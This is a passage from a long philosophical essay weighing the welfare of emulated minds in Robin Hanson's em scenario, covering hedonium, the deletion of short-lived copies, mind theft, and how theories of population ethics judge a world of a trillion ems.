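If hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient, as Shulman guesses, equal shares of them cancel, and whether the total is positive or negative again depends on the workers' mood. But if dolorium were just over 10 per cent more efficient, the total would be negative even with contented workers. Their mood therefore decides the sign only if Shulman's guess is accurate to within about 10 per cent.

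These results also depend heavily on the figure of 10,000. An ordinary em in bliss around the clock produces +240 a day, so hedonium would have to be about 42 times as efficient, by using less computing, feeling better than any human can, or both. If +240 is the maximum, hedonium with 0.1 per cent of all computing supplies 19 per cent of the total when workers average +1, and the total stays negative when they average −1. Hedonium would need about 0.4 per cent of all computing to bring that negative total up to zero. If workers were happier, averaging +23 a day, even hedonium at 10,000 would supply only 30 per cent of the total.

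A share of 0.1 per cent would cost little. With wages 10 per cent above subsistence, it would take a hundredth of workers' surplus, and with wages 1 per cent above, a tenth. Shulman thinks that quite weak benevolence, or the hedonism of a few agents who turned themselves into hedonium, might be enough. Another reader of his essay expected competition to eliminate agents who spend resources in this way, leaving little hedonium or dolorium. The reader also thought the two would tend to appear together, because if a powerful group cared about pleasure, its rivals could extort resources from it by threatening to make dolorium.

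Shulman asked in reply whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. There is some reason for optimism, because an extortionist never has to carry out a threat that works, whereas someone who gets their way by promising pleasure has to provide it. But threats sometimes fail, and the extortionist may then carry them out so that others believe the next one.

So for a hedonist who accepts figures like these, the workers' mood may not settle whether an em world is good or bad. Even if em lawyers disliked their work, the hedonist would need to know what the other 0.1 per cent of the computers were used for.

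### Whether pleasure alone makes a life worth living

None of this would improve the lawyers' lives. An em whose days add up to −1 has a slightly bad life even if there is hedonium running nearby. Hedonium would change whether em lives are worth living only if it contained lives itself, and many people doubt that pleasure alone could make a life good.

The best-known argument for that doubt comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brain. He thought we would have reason not to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the feeling of it. Most people say they would refuse, according to the title of lukeprog's post *Most people say they wouldn't choose the pleasure machine*.

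Hanson's ems live in virtual reality, but unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, they have friends who are real minds and clients who rely on the contracts they write. A wireheaded em is worse off than someone in the machine, who at least has the experience of writing a novel. People who would refuse the machine should therefore object even more to wireheading, and some who would accept the machine might still want more than pleasure alone.

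Hedonists can reply that people refuse the machine for reasons that have little to do with well-being. They may fear that it will break, or feel they owe something to their families. Someone who discovered that the last 40 years of their life had taken place in the machine might be just as reluctant to leave. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) also argues directly that nothing can benefit people unless it affects their experiences. If success or fame could benefit someone without being felt, it should be able to do so after death. But van Gogh's fame after his death does not make his lonely life any less unfortunate. If Bramble is right, a real achievement cannot make a life better than an imitation that feels the same. A critic could reply that achievements benefit only people who are alive to pursue them, though Bramble would ask why being alive should matter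 if feeling the benefit does not.

Bramble's answer to the experience machine also emphasises diversity in a person's pleasures, which could weaken the hedonist case for hedonium. If repeating the same pleasure adds little to a life, ten seconds of bliss on a loop would be a poor life even by a hedonist's standards, and adding variety would take more computing. A designer might avoid this problem by giving each repetition to a new subject, for whom it would be the first and only pleasure, but the result would then be even harder to see as anyone's life.

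Suppose an em lawyer hears that she has won a case she spent three years on. Engineers copy her ten seconds of delight and run them over and over, without any memory of the case or the client. Leaving other people out of the loop would take less computing power, since minds that know one another have to keep track of one another. The loop might be full of pleasure, but nothing in it remembers a past, pursues a project or looks forward to anything. Critics of hedonism conclude that a universe full of such loops would contain a great deal of pleasure but no happy lives.

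Someone who would see little value in the loop if it were possible already cares about something besides pleasure. A hedonist therefore can't answer the objection by saying that consciousness might require memory and plans, so anything that felt pleasure would have something like a life. A more consistent hedonist would say that the loop has a subject for as long as it runs, and that those ten seconds are good for that subject. The loop would then pass the test of more pleasure than displeasure, but its subject could not want to continue or be glad to have existed, because it has no thoughts about its future or past.

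Rejecting hedonism would not make hedonium worthless either. Pluralists think several kinds of thing are good for us, and Pummer (2017) observes that most of them count pleasure as one. They would have to grant that the loop has some value unless they thought pleasure counted only as part of a larger life. The most reasonable conclusion is that the loop could be a good experience without being a good life. A hedonist can add it to the value of the world, but it is not an example of an em whose life is worth living.

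In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers happy minds that do have lives. He imagines a future in which machines do everything better than people can, and asks what would be left to live for. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, describes Bostrom as broadly optimistic. Immense pleasure and experiences of great beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, and machines could set people engaging challenges, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, such lives would lack one ingredient of meaning, because nobody's efforts would produce anything of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough.

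Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so we cannot tell whether more pleasure compensates for a shortage of meaning. Comparing em workers with blissful retirees raises the same problem. The example worker's contracts matter to its clients, which gives it something that Bostrom's utopians lack, but its day totals −2. A retiree with friends, memories and invented challenges might have a day totaling +160, at +10 for each of 16 waking hours. Only someone who placed an extremely high value on useful work would prefer the worker's life.

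Such a retiree needs a whole mind, however, and would take about as much computing to run as a worker. If workers averaged +1 and 0.1 per cent of computing went to such retirees instead of to hedonium, the retirees would supply about 14 per cent of total welfare. If workers averaged −1, offsetting them would take about 0.6 per cent of computing.

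## Counting short lives, deleted copies and mistreated ones

The example worker has six hours of leisure a day. However, Hanson expects most ems running at any moment to be spurs, which remember leisure but have none of their own. An average over long-lived workers can therefore mislead us about the em world as a whole.

Suppose that 8 of every 10 ems awake at a given moment are spurs at work, and the other 2 live like the example worker. If an hour of work feels like −1 and an hour of leisure like +3, the worker's day totals +8, or +0.5 for each of its 16 waking hours. The average across all 10 ems is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7 an hour. With these invented figures, the average hour is bad even though every long-lived em has a good life.

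The problem remains even if a spur's hours count as part of the life of the em that sent it out. If the worker sends out five three-hour spurs a day, they add 5 × 3 × (−1) = −15 to its +8, for a combined total of −7. Spurs copied from a rested em might enjoy their work more than the worker does by late afternoon, but if they don't, they have no evening to make up for it.

### Minds that love life and end anyway

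In a post on what he called Malthusian copying, Stuart Armstrong objected that a competitive upload world would keep killing minds that love life. This worry about short lives has little to do with how the hours feel. Competition favours uploads that value life even when it is, in Hanson's words, "hard or short". But if demand for its trade falls, a worker on subsistence pay can no longer pay for its hardware, and a copy of someone else takes its place. Armstrong does not accept that copying one upload makes up for deleting another that wanted to go on living.

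If 1 per cent of a trillion long-lived workers lost their hardware each subjective year, there would be 10 billion deletions about every nine calendar hours. Yet that rate is only slightly above the death rate of humans today. Hanson replied to Armstrong that almost any competitive scenario contains a lot of death if we define death broadly and look at a large enough scale. He is right that the raw count mostly reflects how many ems there are and how fast they run, so deaths per year of life are a fairer measure.

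That rate might be much higher than 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a firm can immediately replace a deleted digital mind with a copy of the newest edition. Firms would have a reason to erase a mind as soon as another could earn more on the same hardware. The erased minds would be mature but only recently created, and could have lived for a long time if someone had paid to keep them running.

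Some older workers would escape deletion by retiring to a slower speed. Hanson also says that ems need not suffer "sudden unexpected death". Caplan quoted that passage on Econlib as an example of how Hanson overstates the quality of ems' lives. The claim is plausible for accidents, because a team could restart a lost colleague from a recent saved copy, but a worker who expects to be deleted would take no comfort from it.

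If spurs last three hours each, nearly 3,000 of them would end for every year of life they lived between them. Hanson answers that an em deciding whether to end a spur asks "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Should I die?" He compares it to going to a party after taking a drug that will erase all memory of the evening. One of his readers thought this comparison assumed what it was meant to prove, because the partygoer's brain keeps working through the night, while a spur's stops. A closer comparison would be a drug that reset the brain to its exact state that afternoon, and it is less obvious that someone at the party should be relaxed about the coming reset.

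The same reader doubted that selection would lead ems to see the end of a spur as forgetting. Selection might equally favour ems that see it as death but are willing to die, as a honeybee is when it stings.

Hanson also told Armstrong that many endings need not mean that many ems feel terror, because terror depends far more on "framing and psychology". He is probably right about terror, but an em's calmness is weak evidence that ending it does no harm, since employers would copy the ems that stay calm.

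Experience could also produce a false sense of safety. In another online discussion, a participant said that as an upload he would earn his living by making a thousand copies of himself, having them all work for an hour, and then deleting all but one, chosen at random. He expected to feel sure of surviving after a few rounds. He probably would, because only the surviving copy would be left to have the feeling. After ten rounds, that copy would remember surviving ten times, though 9,990 others had been deleted.

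### What a spur and an obsolete worker lose

Philosophers disagree about whether and why death is bad for the one who dies. Their accounts lead to different conclusions about a spur that ends after three hours while a nearly identical copy carries on, and about a worker whose employer deletes it as obsolete when no close copy is left.

Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. On his view, being ended harms neither the spur nor the worker, and the only bad thing is any fear they feel beforehand. Hanson's remark about framing would then answer most of Armstrong's objection. But Epicurus's view also implies that painlessly killing a happy 20-year-old in her sleep doesn't harm her, which few people can believe.

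According to the deprivation account, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in 1970, death is bad for someone because of the good life it takes away. If the obsolete worker would have had another 50 subjective years at +8 a day, deletion deprives it of 146,000 points. If those years would have been at −2 a day, deletion spares it 36,500 points of displeasure. So a hedonist who thinks that em lives are bad cannot also complain that deletion deprives ems of something. Armstrong's objection therefore requires either that the deleted minds had good lives ahead of them or that a wish to live matters regardless of how life feels.

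The spur could also have lived another 50 years, so on the deprivation account it loses as much as the worker does, unless the surviving copy's future counts as its own. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying young when one could have lived long may be a large deprivation, or very unfair if others live long lives. Either could give such minds a strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

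A firm could reply that it would never have made the spur if it had to keep it running. The spur does gain three hours compared with never existing, but it loses 50 years compared with carrying on, and only the second comparison matters to whether ending the spur is bad for it. The parents in Schwitzgebel's example, who planned to kill their child at nine, could make the same argument. The firm has a better excuse, because at subsistence wages the hardware that kept one spur alive could have run someone else instead.

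Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), argues that the badness of a death depends on more than the size of the lost future. A newborn who dies loses more years than a 20-year-old does, but most people think the 20-year-old's death is worse. McMahan explains this by discounting the lost future according to how weakly the individual is connected to it by such things as memory, intention and character. A newborn has almost no such connections, but a three-hour-old spur has an adult's memories and plans. If the spur's connection to its future averaged 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, its loss would be 0.6 × 146,000 = 87,600 points, the same as for a long-lived worker with equally strong connections.

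If psychological connections are all that matter, the surviving copy makes a difference, because the spur is connected to that copy's future almost as closely as to its own, and only three hours of memories disappear. McMahan would not accept this, because he thinks that a person's future also requires the same brain to keep working. *My attitude towards death* (2022) describes a similar choice between caring about continuity and caring about how similar a successor is to oneself. Someone who cares about similarity could identify with many successors at once, including some far away in space or time. On that view, Hanson is roughly right about spurs. If continuity matters instead, the spur loses its whole future, however many copies survive.

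People's choices may not settle which view is correct. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* compares two options. In both, your own simulation has a 1 per cent chance of surviving. Your copy is certain to live forever in the first option but has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving in the second. The first is better if the copy's survival matters at all. Most of us would choose it, but we would also choose it if the copy were replaced by a sister, even though nobody thinks we survive through our sisters.

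Armstrong's objection is strongest for the obsolete worker, which has no close copies. It may have clan-mates, but they might have split from it a subjective century ago, and Hanson says it is unclear whether identity fades gradually as copies diverge or breaks at some point. His reply about remembering works well for spurs if similarity is what matters, but it doesn't cover the obsolete worker.

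### Counting by copy, clan or hour

A thousand spurs that last three hours each live for 3,000 hours in total, which equals the waking hours of one worker that lasts about 188 days. The table compares the two cases, using +3 for an hour of leisure and two invented scores for an hour of work.

| | 1,000 spurs | One worker |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lived | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Endings, counted by copy | 1,000 | 1 |
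| Endings, counted by clan, if the clan survives | 0 | 0 |
| Total if work feels like −1 | −3,000 | +1,500 |
| Total if work feels like +0.5 | +1,500 | about +4,300 |

If each copy counts separately, the spurs have a thousand times as many deaths as the worker over the same number of hours. The totals differ because the worker spends three-eighths of its hours at leisure. These totals leave out any harm from the endings themselves, and even a tiny harm would matter. If work feels like +0.5, counting each ending as −1.5, which is as much as an em gains from half an hour of leisure, would reduce the spurs' total to zero but barely affect the worker's. Shulman and Bostrom note more generally that if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it cuts off, rapid turnover makes each year of life worse.

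Counting by clan leaves out all these deaths. This is reasonable if what we mind about a death is the loss of a character, skills and memories, since the clan still has nearly all of them. It is a poor way to count feelings, because a clan has no feelings beyond those of its members. If one copy is in agony and a million are content, the agony is just as bad for the copy that has it. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. A hedonist can count hours of experience without settling this, but anyone who thinks death is bad in itself has to settle it.

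Running speed also affects the count. A thousand retirees at human speed together experience as many subjective hours in a calendar day as one worker running a thousand times faster, and they cost about the same to run. But a census would count a thousand retirees and only one worker. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. That seems correct, since a fast em has more thoughts and feelings in a day than a slow one.

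Slow retirement is worth much less in subjective time than it sounds. A firm might retire all its spurs instead of ending them. If a machine runs three-hour spurs one after another at a thousand times human speed, it gets through 8,000 of them in a calendar day. A spur retired to a thousandth of human speed needs only a millionth of the hardware a working spur uses, so a day's retirees add only 0.8 per cent to the hardware in use. But after 125 days there are a million retirees, and together they use as much hardware as the working spur.

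The firm could slow its retired spurs to a millionth of human speed, the slowest in Hanson's range. They would cost almost nothing apart from storage, and each would experience about half a minute per calendar year. In a two-year em era, a retired spur would live about one minute longer than a deleted one. Almost every em would be alive and retired, but almost all the time that ems experienced would still be work. Retirement would save these spurs from a serious loss only if whoever came after the em era was willing to speed them up again, and Hanson warns that a collapse or revolution could kill slow retirees first.

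### Stolen, enslaved and tortured copies

Some lives could be far worse than average. Hanson expects ems to worry more about "mind theft" than about the end of a particular copy. In mind theft, someone steals a copy of an em's mental state and can then enslave or torture it.

He also expects ems to have a good deal of protection. They would take care when sending themselves across a network, check the identity of those they deal with and keep reliable records of how often they had been copied. Virtual worlds would block direct violence. Mind theft would provoke moral outrage and attract charitable efforts to stop it, and ems would usually have a right to suicide. Some ems would give up part of this protection by making themselves "open source", free for anyone to copy, including abusers.

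Low wages should also protect ems somewhat, because they leave slave-owners little profit, as Hanson told Gizmodo. But an owner might still gain by taking away leisure. If the example worker earns 1.10 for 10 hours' work, a thief who made a stolen copy work all 16 waking hours at the same pace would earn 1.76 a day and spend 1.00 running it. Free spurs already work without time off, though, and would compete for the same jobs, so much of this profit would probably disappear. Caplan's worry about life-or-death incentives would still apply to owners who could get more work from a frightened em than from a willing one.

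Thieves might want secrets or a ransom instead of labour. A stolen lawyer knows her clients' secrets, and her clan might pay to keep her from harm. A clan could discourage kidnappers by refusing ever to pay, though the first few captives might suffer while it earned that reputation. A thief after secrets could avoid violence. Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional tests inside simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so a thief could use a similar simulation to make the lawyer believe she was at her own desk. The theft would still wrong her, but she might have an ordinary afternoon, no worse than if she had not been stolen.

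Economic incentives do less to deter torture done for its own sake. A reader of Hanson's book argued online that a sadist will eventually obtain a copy of almost anyone who uploads, and could then torture many copies at once. He concluded, not quite seriously, that an altruist should destroy people's brains before anyone can scan them.

His premise is plausible for large clans. If each of a clan's million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of being stolen in a subjective year, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one theft in the first year, and a theft is almost certain within ten. The risk to any one copy is still only about 1 in 10,000 over a century. Someone who identifies with every similar copy should expect one of them to be stolen, but must also count the far larger number that are never harmed.

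Hanson replied that torture is not usually profitable, so most em experience won't be torture. Even if some cruel people were rich enough to pay for a lot of it, he said, it would be a small fraction of em experience. He added that anyone troubled by the absolute amount should object to every growing future.

He is probably right about the fraction, but a small fraction of the em world could still be many people. If torture took up one hour in 10,000, a world of a trillion ems running at the same speed would contain 100 million victims at any moment. Torturing ems need not be expensive either. The reader who raised the problem assumed that an efficient emulation would use 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, and that an American household uses 900 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month. On those figures, one household's electricity could run about 60 minds at human speed. How heavily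 their suffering should count against everyone else's happiness is a question about the world's total welfare.

Security therefore matters more here than profit. Hanson thinks ems would have many ways to prevent mind theft, but he lists "more difficult computer security" among the variations on his scenario. Another is hardware specific to each clan. If a clan's minds could run only on its own machines, a thief would have to steal a machine as well as a file, though the clan would find it harder to rent capacity when it needed more copies.

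Prevention matters so much because the other protections depend on someone outside knowing about the crime. Theft leaves the original in place, so it may go unnoticed, and police cannot look for a copy that nobody knows is missing. A right to suicide would not help either, because the captor controls the software and can withhold the means. Even if a captive deleted itself, the captor could restart it from a saved copy.

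## Adding up a whole world of lives

Someone could agree that almost every em would have a life worth living and still think that creating the em world would be a mistake. Whether such a world is good also depends on how we add up the value of different lives and on what would exist instead.

In his online discussion with Armstrong, Hanson was pressed to compare his scenario with life now. He doubted that anyone could choose between the two. But compared with a future without ems, he said, his scenario would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway. "That sounds good to me," he wrote. A reader of his blog argued that the arrival of ems would be glorious only if their lives were "awesomely fun", and that lives merely worth living would make it "moderately good" at best.

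Hanson asked his readers whether the lives of the workaholics around them were worth at least a tenth as much as typical human lives. With a trillion ems and 8 billion humans, there would be 125 ems for each human. If an em's life were worth only a tenth as much as a human's, the ems would still contribute more than 12 times as much value as the humans. This conclusion holds only if a population's value is the sum of the values of its lives, which many philosophers deny.

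### Parfit's repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that for any population with excellent lives, there is a much larger one with greater total well-being, although every life in it is barely worth living. If a greater total is better, the larger population is better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. *More Lives Better Than Good Lives*, a 2026 chapter on the problem, suggests that the conclusion is hard to avoid, however absurd it sounds.

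Parfit's mere addition paradox begins much like Hanson's comment. The version below uses invented numbers. Each person's score is the average over their waking hours on the scale from −10 to +10, and everyone lives for the same number of hours. An em with a score of +0.5 works 10 hours a day at −1 and rests for 6 hours at +3.

1. Start with 8 billion humans at +2.
2. Add 1 trillion ems at +0.5 without making any human worse off. This does not seem to make the world worse, since it harms nobody and the newcomers have lives worth living.
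3. Share things out so that all 1.008 trillion are at +0.52. The total rises from 516 billion to 524 billion and the inequality disappears, which seems to be an improvement.
4. So a world of 1.008 trillion at +0.52 is better than a world of 8 billion at +2.

Hanson asserted something like step 2 but didn't address step 3, which in an em world might mean taking the humans' capital. A defender of property rights could say that nobody should take it, but this wouldn't show that the result would be worse.

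Some philosophers accept step 4. If Tännsjö is right that most comfortable people live only slightly above zero, the enormous population would have lives much like ours. The phrase "barely worth living" may also lead people to picture lives that are actually bad. Both points are fair, but they don't remove the discomfort of trading a world of delightful lives for a vast number of dull ones.

### What theories of population value imply

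The table compares a world without ems to one with a trillion of them, at +0.5 and at −0.5. It assumes that zero is in the right place and leaves out hedonium, which could outweigh every figure. Totals are in billions.

| Theory | No ems | Ems at +0.5 | Ems at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 16 | 516 (better) | −484 (worse) |
| Average view | 2.00 | 0.51 (worse) | −0.48 (worse) |
| Critical level of 1 | 8 | −492 (worse) | −1,492 (worse) |
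| Person-affecting, all new lives neutral | 16 | 16 (no different) | 16 (no different) |
| Person-affecting, bad new lives count | 16 | 16 (no different) | −484 (worse) |
| Only suffering counts | – | Worse | Worse |

On the total view, adding the contented ems makes the world about 32 times as good. If we counted a calendar year instead of equal lives, the total would rise about 31,000-fold, because ems running at a thousand times human speed would live a thousand times as many hours as the humans did. The main objection to the view is that it leads to the repugnant conclusion.

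Someone who cares about average well-being avoids that conclusion but has to say that the ems make the world worse, although they are glad to exist and harm nobody. Stranger still, if everyone is miserable and well-being averages −5, the average view counts adding people at −4 as an improvement, because it raises the average.

Critical-level theorists say that a life adds value only if its well-being exceeds some positive level. With a level of 1, the sum for the em world is:

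- 8 × (2 − 1) + 1,000 × (0.5 − 1) = 8 − 500 = −492

This also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that creating people with bad lives can be better than creating a larger number with mildly good ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Creating the trillion ems at +0.5 lowers the sum by 500 billion, while creating 100 billion people at −3 would lower it by only 400 billion.

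If the critical level applies to the total points in a lifetime, short lives are less likely to reach it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, points out that a future of happy but very short-lived digital beings might then have negative value. A spur that works for three hours at +0.5 points an hour gains 1.5 points. With a critical level of 2 points per life, each spur would count as −0.5, whereas a long-lived worker would pass the level within a day. MacAskill notes that one can read a critical level as the total view combined with a belief that death is bad in itself, so that each death subtracts a fixed amount.

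On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The humans exist either way, so on this view the ems' arrival is good or bad depending on how it affects them. Caplan expected humans to live well off their capital, but on Econlib he also considered the risk that ems would seize human property. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance in one human year would be around 40 per cent, because ems would live through millennia in that time. He thinks real ems would be too docile to try. On a person-affecting view, this risk could matter more than how a trillion ems feel.

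Neutrality about new lives is hard to state consistently. Suppose adding an em at +0.5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same em at +2. The two resulting worlds should then be equally good, even though the em is better off in the second. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, quote the philosopher Hilary Greaves on how remarkably difficult it is to build an acceptable theory around neutrality. Someone who is neutral about all new lives must also be neutral about creating a trillion miserable ems. Most people who like the view therefore say that bad new lives make a world worse, and then have to explain why good ones don't make it better.

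Other theories give suffering extra weight. MacAskill, allowing for uncertainty about which moral theory is right, tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. For the em at +0.5, ten hours at −1 and six at +3 balance if displeasure counts 1.8 times as much as pleasure. If it counts four times as much, the day totals 10 × (−4) + 6 × 3 = −22. MacAskill may have meant worse things than dull hours of drafting, but a theorist who weights every displeasure this way would call most of these lives bad for the world. If only suffering counts, an empty world would be better than ours, and any em with a single unpleasant hour makes the world worse.

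Extreme suffering divides people more sharply. If one em in 10,000 were being tortured at any moment, and each victim counted as −10, the victims would subtract only about 1 billion from the ems' total of 500 billion. Each would have to count as −5,000 to cancel the rest. But some people think that no number of pleasant evenings could outweigh torture. At a thousand times human speed, 100 million victims would endure 100 billion years of torture in a calendar year, roughly a year for every human who has ever lived. Sotala and Gloor use the term "astronomical suffering outcome" for a world where a fraction of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history combined. An em world could qualify even if nearly all its lives were good. They expect classical utilitarians to want to avoid such an outcome but perhaps to accept it in exchange for greater happiness.

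Moving the ems from +0.5 to −0.5 reverses the verdict only on the total view, though it also turns a neutral verdict into an unfavourable one for those who count bad new lives but not good ones. On the other theories in the table, the verdict is the same at both levels. With a critical level of 1, ems improve the world only if their well-being is above +1, and on the average view only if it is above +2. It is therefore a mistake to treat "above zero" as "good enough" without naming the theory that makes it so.

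### Whether a billion similar lives count a billion times

So far, every em has counted as a full extra life. But Hanson expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand people, so a population of a trillion would include about a billion copies of each. The physicist Adrian Kent asks in *Replication Ethics* (2017) whether enabling the same life *N* times is *N* times as valuable as enabling it once.

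He imagines that we can emulate Alice's life on *N* computers at once or *N* times in succession on one computer, or emulate the lives of *N* different people. Nothing outside the computers affects the emulations, so Alice's lives are identical in every detail. If each of them counts in full, repeating Alice's life is more efficient than emulating different people, because scanning one brain should take fewer resources than scanning *N*, though many people would feel that something was missing.

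Members of a clan differ more than Kent's Alices, since each has its own daily life and friends. They might still count for less under a new theory in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). MacAskill, who developed it with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, offers it as a candidate for the theory Parfit was looking for, which would avoid the repugnant conclusion without implying something equally unacceptable. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains the idea with a map of all possible kinds of experience. The first lives of a given kind light up their region brightly. Further lives of that kind add less and less light, until the region can get no brighter.

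As a crude version of this, suppose a clan can add at most as much value as a million of its members counted in full. A thousand clans at +0.5 would then add 0.5 billion to the humans' 16 billion. The em world would still be better than the human one, but by 3 per cent instead of 32-fold.

A ceiling also helps with fanaticism, another problem that Forethought raises for the total view. For any guaranteed utopia, a totalist should prefer some gamble with a tiny chance of a vast enough population. Limiting how much value similar lives can add makes such gambles less attractive. But the lawyer who joins a clan after the first million enjoys her evening as much as the others do, and it's hard to accept that her enjoyment adds almost nothing. If misery had a ceiling too, a billion wretched copies would be scarcely worse than a million.

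### Choosing the alternative

Hanson reaches his favourable verdict by comparing a world with ems to one without them. His scenario does less well against other em worlds. Suppose the demand for all em labour resembles the demand for lawyers described earlier, with pay halving whenever the amount of labour quadruples.

- **Guaranteed leisure.** A law gives every em 8 hours of leisure and 8 of work. Ems must cover their running costs in fewer hours, so hourly pay has to be 25 per cent higher. Employers then buy less labour, and 800 billion ems find work. Their average hour is +1.
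- **Limited copying.** A cap holds the population to 500 billion, and each em works only 5 hours. A quarter of the labour at twice the hourly pay still covers everyone's costs, and the average hour rises to +1.75.
- **Enhanced workers.** Every em has a tweak that adds a point to each hour and 2 per cent to its running cost. About 960 billion find work, with an average hour of +1.5.

| World | Ems (billions) | Total (billions) | Average | Sum with a critical level of 1 (billions) |
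|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ems | 0 | 16 | 2.00 | 8 |
| Free copying | 1,000 | 516 | 0.51 | −492 |
| Guaranteed leisure | 800 | 816 | 1.01 | 8 |
| Limited copying | 500 | 891 | 1.75 | 383 |
| Enhanced workers | 960 | 1,456 | 1.50 | 488 |

Even on the total view, free copying ranks above only the world without ems. Halving the population does not halve the total, because the remaining ems have much more leisure. This result depends on leisure feeling much better than work. If the two felt equally good, extra leisure would add nothing and the largest population would have the highest total.

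With a critical level of 1, the guarantee of leisure makes the em world exactly as good as having no ems, and the other two reforms make it much better. On the average view, having no ems remains best. Someone with a person-affecting view may not care whether ems are created, but should still care how copying works if they are. This is because any em that would exist with or without the cap is better off with it, and on this view ems that never exist are not harmed.

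People on both sides of the debate change what they compare an em's life with. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson reassures readers that almost all humans earned near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replies that no middle-class parents would be comforted to hear this about their own child. But those parents are comparing subsistence with the comfortable life their child might have had, whereas an extra copy of an em would usually not exist otherwise. Caplan's reply would be stronger if it compared Hanson's ems with a smaller number of better-paid ones. Hanson's defenders make the opposite mistake if they answer a proposal to limit copying by saying that ems are better off existing than not existing.

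### How much better the future could be

The best alternatives may be far better than anything in the table. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects that if we survive, the future will be less than 10 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing every threat to survival would gain 2 per cent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible if we survive would gain 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9).

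Moorhouse and MacAskill give a simple model of how a future could look good and still fall far short. In their model, the future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages a half, but their product averages only about 3 per cent of the maximum. People might not notice what was missing, because they could engineer their own preferences to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. A clan of ems chosen for loving their work could be satisfied with such circumstances without any engineering.

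They also think a society could give digital beings too few rights or too many. If owners can treat digital beings however they like, those beings may be much worse off than they could have been. If each digital being has a vote, a fast-growing digital population will soon be the majority and control how society works, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values are especially important.

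*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that none of the factors in the model can fall below zero, although we could easily produce a future of negative value. This is a serious omission for judging ems, since a world of ems at −0.5 would have negative value. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren, and could be radically better than the world today. By the same reasoning, a trillion ems at +0.5 could be enormously good and still fall far short of the best possible future.

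Even if only a few possible outcomes are good, a good one may still be likely if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. This gives little reason for optimism about Hanson's baseline, in which nobody makes a special effort to steer the outcome.

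*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future has positive net value. In the em world, even a small uncertainty about the value of an average em's hour can leave us not knowing whether the total is positive. If we know only that this value lies between −0.5 and +0.5, the world's total could be anywhere from −484 billion to +516 billion.

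### Whether anyone could choose

Bostrom argued in 2004 that if competition would otherwise eliminate the kinds of life we value, only global coordination could protect them. He calls minds that keep their consciousness and their enjoyment of love, art or play "eudaemonic". It would not be enough for a few of them to survive, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported many more.

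One way to protect such minds would be to stop joyless competitors from arising. Bostrom thinks this is hopeless, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and preventing new competitors might mean banning all experimentation. The remaining option is to change the conditions of competition, for example by taxing minds that outsource their abilities and subsidising those that don't.

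He doubts that eudaemonic minds could manage this by spending their own money. More productive rivals might rob them or win over governments, and their values might drift over the generations. Even if everyone wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each person would have a reason to let others pay for it.

A single country could impose the taxes, but it would fall behind countries that did not. If it guaranteed ems leisure, for instance, an hour of their labour would cost 25 per cent more there than in a neighbouring country without the guarantee. The first country could refuse to buy its neighbour's labour, but its economy would then grow more slowly. Bostrom therefore thinks the taxes would require a singleton, which might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared moral code with its own means of enforcement.

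Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to assume competition won't eliminate valuable lives. He also warns that a singleton could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) raises a similar worry and recommends adapting existing liberal institutions instead of inventing radical new ones. It criticises "viatopia", MacAskill's name for a society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, as liberal in the abstract but at risk of becoming illiberal in practice. Laws on working hours are a familiar liberal institution, so guaranteed leisure would fit this advice, but enforcing the guarantee among competing countries would still require much of the coordination Bostrom describes.

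Hanson told Armstrong's readers that people overestimate their influence on such large and distant matters, and that we can't choose between uploads, other forms of AI and nothing. He thought we might bring about an em world a little sooner, or make the transition more stable. Yet he also told Armstrong that his own analysis could help people find policies that would push the future in the direction they favoured. When someone pointed out the tension, another participant replied that even someone with little influence should think about how to use it.

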